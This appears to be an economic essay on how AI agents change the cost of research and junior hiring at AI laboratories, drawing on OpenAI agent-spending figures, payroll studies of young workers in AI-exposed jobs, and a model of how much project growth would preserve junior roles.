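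OpenAI has kept hiring researchers in at least one field. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving from other work, and the aftermath of July's security incident. The figure doesn't separate hires from transfers, or junior staff from senior staff.

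Outsiders can also study laboratories through their job advertisements. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced an analysis of 1,604 postings by Chinese AI laboratories. Postings can show what experience employers ask for, but they are an unreliable guide to how many people get jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, point out that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them.

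Laboratories may keep offering internships even if an agent could finish an intern's project sooner, because a few months of working with someone shows whether they are worth hiring.

The best-known pay figures are for star researchers. In June 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This is a competitor's account of offers to established researchers, so it can't be used to estimate what newcomers earn.

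### What agents cost compared with people

OpenAI has published much more about how heavily its researchers use agents. The table shows the value of that use at the prices customers pay. The February and June figures come from an OpenAI chart, and the September figures are calculated from the growth rates that EconoTimes gives for October.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
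|---|---|---|
| February | Close to $0 | |
| June | About $150 | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | About $1,480 | About $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |
| October's rate over 250 working days | $600,000 | $5.75 million |

The median researcher's use of agents rose fourfold between mid-August and October, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. From September to October it grew 62%, a slightly slower rate of one doubling every six weeks. If use kept doubling monthly, the median researcher would be using almost $10 million worth of agents a day by October 2027, so growth has to slow fairly soon. Some of the rise may come from more expensive models and changes in how agents behave rather than from extra work.

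OpenAI doesn't pay list price to run its own models, and Mink notes in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that the company hasn't disclosed its internal cost. If that cost is 40% of the list price, OpenAI would spend $960 a day on the models for the median researcher. OpenAI has estimated that monitoring the agents adds about 20% to the computing they use, which would bring the total to $1,152 a day, or $288,000 a year.

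If chips are scarce, the real cost could be much higher, possibly close to the full list price, because OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. But researchers don't personally pay for the agents, so they may well run some that they wouldn't think worth $2,400 a day.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so $2,400 would buy 16 hours of work. Someone working 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn $300,000, half the list price of the median researcher's agents.

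The median OpenAI researcher's willingness to give up 40% of the team to keep agents allows a rough test of whether the agents are worth the money. The Rundown AI reports that 101 people answered and that the question covered three months of access. If 60 people with agents can replace 100 without them, and a researcher costs C a year and their agents cost A, the two teams cost the same when

100C = 60(C + A), or C = 1.5A

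At list price, A is $600,000, so agents save money if the average researcher costs more than $900,000 a year. At the illustrative internal cost of $288,000, the threshold drops to $432,000. Both thresholds are probably too low, because a few heavy users raise the average cost of agents well above the median. If one person in ten used $23,000 a day and everyone else used $2,400, the list-price threshold would be about $1.7 million.

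It would be better to compare what agents and people each spend to reach the same result. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) moves towards this by measuring AI performance in money, including spending on labour and experiment compute, on problems that people have already worked hard to optimise.

A laboratory can spend heavily on agents and still afford juniors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. If a junior costs $500,000 a year, employing 100 of them for a year would cost less than half a day of that spending. A laboratory that stops hiring juniors therefore more likely lacks work for them, or seniors to supervise them, than money for their salaries.

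### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied junior employment across the United States using records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

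Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also have reached 1.10 times their old level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so these data show no widespread loss of jobs to AI.

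The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs weren't leaving or losing them at higher rates than before. A laboratory that replaced junior work with agents might also hire fewer junior staff, without any noticeable redundancies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. They distinguished delegation, in which a person hands a task to AI, from collaboration, in which the person and Claude work on it together. Where delegation was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Collaboration had no clear link with young people's employment, but where it was more common, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by about 2 points more. Researchers at OpenAI now delegate whole tasks, so their work increasingly resembles the kind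 in which young people's employment has grown more slowly.

Base pay barely diverged between more and less exposed jobs. This could mean employers adjust by hiring fewer people instead of paying them less, at least at first. But the data leave out bonuses and stock, which can be a large part of pay at an AI company. If a lab halved a new hire's stock grant and kept base salary the same, the data would not show the cut.

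### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

Other things besides AI changed around 2022, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. They compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, using firms they could follow from 2018.

| What they adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
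| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

Higher interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing can lead firms to stop hiring. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and the gap has kept widening since rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and may miss some of the effect on office work.

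Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, followed by a halt in hiring, seems to explain little of the result. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. A broader boom in exposed jobs did play a part. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took employment well below its 2018–2019 level.

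Education is harder to rule out, because adjusting for it halves the gap. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may have been less prepared for work. But jobs that need a degree may be exposed to AI because models are good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these two explanations.

A more serious doubt is that the sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The direction of the change is fairly convincing, but the national effect could be much smaller than 19%.

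### Other studies, and what they mean for AI research

Comparing firms avoids some of these problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), who compared American firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not and also found that fewer people were entering junior jobs. A rise in interest rates affects both groups, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them. But a firm that adopts AI may have been planning to reorganise anyway, and it can be hard to tell from outside which firms have adopted it.

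Other researchers have found little effect or the opposite effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had made little difference to the pay or hours of workers in Denmark. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) summarises two further American studies. Johnston and Makridis found, using data up to 2024, that employment had grown in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have begun earlier.

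The timing of the fall in Tucker's study counts slightly against AI as the cause. In late 2022, ChatGPT could write a short piece of code but was far from able to do a junior employee's job. Employers might have held back because they expected AI to improve, but one would also expect an immediate fall if something else had caused it.

None of these studies covers AI laboratories specifically, and the payroll data probably miss many of them. The sample includes only firms that ADP has followed since January 2021, so it excludes the several laboratories founded after that. The result for 22- to 25-year-olds is more relevant to research engineers who join a laboratory straight after a first degree than to researchers with doctorates, who often start their first job in their late twenties. For 26- to 30-year-olds, the gap in the table's first comparison was only about 5 points and could be due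 to chance.

The studies that found little effect don't apply well to AI laboratories either. Occasionally asking a chatbot for help is very different from running agents that use $2,400 worth of computing a day. Laboratories have handed much more of their work to AI than most employers in these data, but their budgets are also growing much faster, which could offset the effect on junior jobs.

### Tripling the number of projects

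Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects a year, and each takes 900 hours of junior work. That is 90,000 hours, enough for 50 juniors who each work 1,800 hours. If agents cut the junior work to 300 hours per project, the laboratory needs only about 17 juniors. To keep all 50, it has to run 300 projects a year, three times as many as before.

The money saved on juniors can't pay for this by itself. Let s be the share of a project's cost that goes on juniors. Cutting their hours by two thirds lowers the cost of a project by 2s/3, so the same budget pays for 1 / (1 − 2s/3) times as many projects. Junior employment is then the following fraction of what it was:

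(1/3) / (1 − 2s/3) = 1 / (3 − 2s)

If salaries make up a third of a project's cost, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and juniors get half of that, then the junior share of the cost, s, is 1/6. The budget then pays for 12.5% more projects, and the laboratory keeps 37.5% of its junior jobs, or about 19 of the 50. Even if junior pay were the whole cost of a project, junior employment would only stay the same. These figures leave out the cost of the agents, which would reduce the number of projects the laboratory could fund, so some junior jobs are bound to go if the budget is fixed.

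Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. The number of research projects will probably grow more slowly, because much of the new computing power will go to customers, to the agents themselves and to larger experiments. If the computing power for experiments triples each year while the typical experiment doubles in size, a laboratory can run only 1.5 times as many experiments as the year before.

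The outcome also depends on whether agents end up doing more than two thirds of the junior work. The table shows junior employment as a percentage of its original level.

| Yearly growth in projects | After 1 year | After 3 years, if hours fall only once | After 3 years, if hours fall by two thirds every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 50% | 113% | 13% |
| 2× | 67% | 267% | 30% |
| 3× | 100% | 900% | 100% |

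A fast-growing laboratory could recover from one large fall in junior hours within a few years, but it would struggle to recover if hours fell that much every year. Agents' success rates rose quickly in 2026, which suggests that repeated falls are possible. Adding chips may not be enough to make up for them, because 300 projects need three times as much direction from senior researchers as 100 do, unless each project takes less of their time.

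The laboratories also need someone to keep paying for their growth. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reports that an OpenAI study found no statistically significant correlation between companies' AI use and their revenue per employee. AI may still be helping these companies in ways that revenue doesn't yet reflect. But customers who can't make money from AI won't pay for laboratory budgets to triple year after year.

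For now, the leading laboratories could probably meet the condition if they chose to, but most university groups on fixed grants couldn't. Newcomers' hours also need not fall as far as in the example, because each project may still need much of their time if they direct agents and check results. However, a laboratory might prefer to give that work to someone with more experience.

### Who gains and who loses

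Senior researchers have the most to gain as long as they remain better than AI at directing research, but the gains will probably be uneven. In October, researchers at the 90th percentile of agent computing use used nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. Some of them may have learned to direct far more work than their colleagues, but they may also waste more computing.

Agents can write software that a small group could never have paid an engineer to build, so academics without large computing budgets are better off than before. But they may still fall further behind the laboratories. At list price, a professor with $100,000 could pay for 42 days of agent use at the OpenAI median. A group of five using agents at that rate all year would need $3 million.

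Mink points out that laboratory staff can also use new models before anyone outside, which gives them longer to learn how to work with them. Smaller organisations would have to pay for repeated runs and find people to supervise the agents. OpenAI's spending doesn't show how much of this an academic group needs, and a group that picks questions it can answer with small models may need far less. An academic group will be at the greatest disadvantage when it competes with a laboratory on the same question.

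A newcomer can now do research without joining a laboratory. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* argues that people used to need an institution for specialised labour, software development and coordination, and that agents now give them these directly. In AI research, for example, a night of experiments with Karpathy's autoresearch, which uses a single GPU, costs around $20 at $2.50 an hour, plus the cost of the agent.

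An AI agent can be very cheap or very expensive to run, depending on how the user pays. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent program OpenClaw, ran up a monthly OpenAI bill of $1.3 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. OpenAI let OpenClaw's users run agents through a $23 monthly subscription. Anthropic blocked its own subscribers from doing this because it judged that a flat fee couldn't cover the computing. Newcomers who rely on such subscriptions could lose access whenever a company changes its terms.

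Newcomers who work alone also lack experienced colleagues to learn from and large clusters of chips. A finished project used to be good evidence that an applicant could do research, but employers may now find it hard to tell whether the applicant or the agent made the important decisions. If laboratories therefore rely more on recommendations and well-known universities, outsiders will lose some of what they gained from agents. It would be fairer to ask applicants why they ran each experiment and what they would have done if it had failed, but this takes up senior researchers' time.
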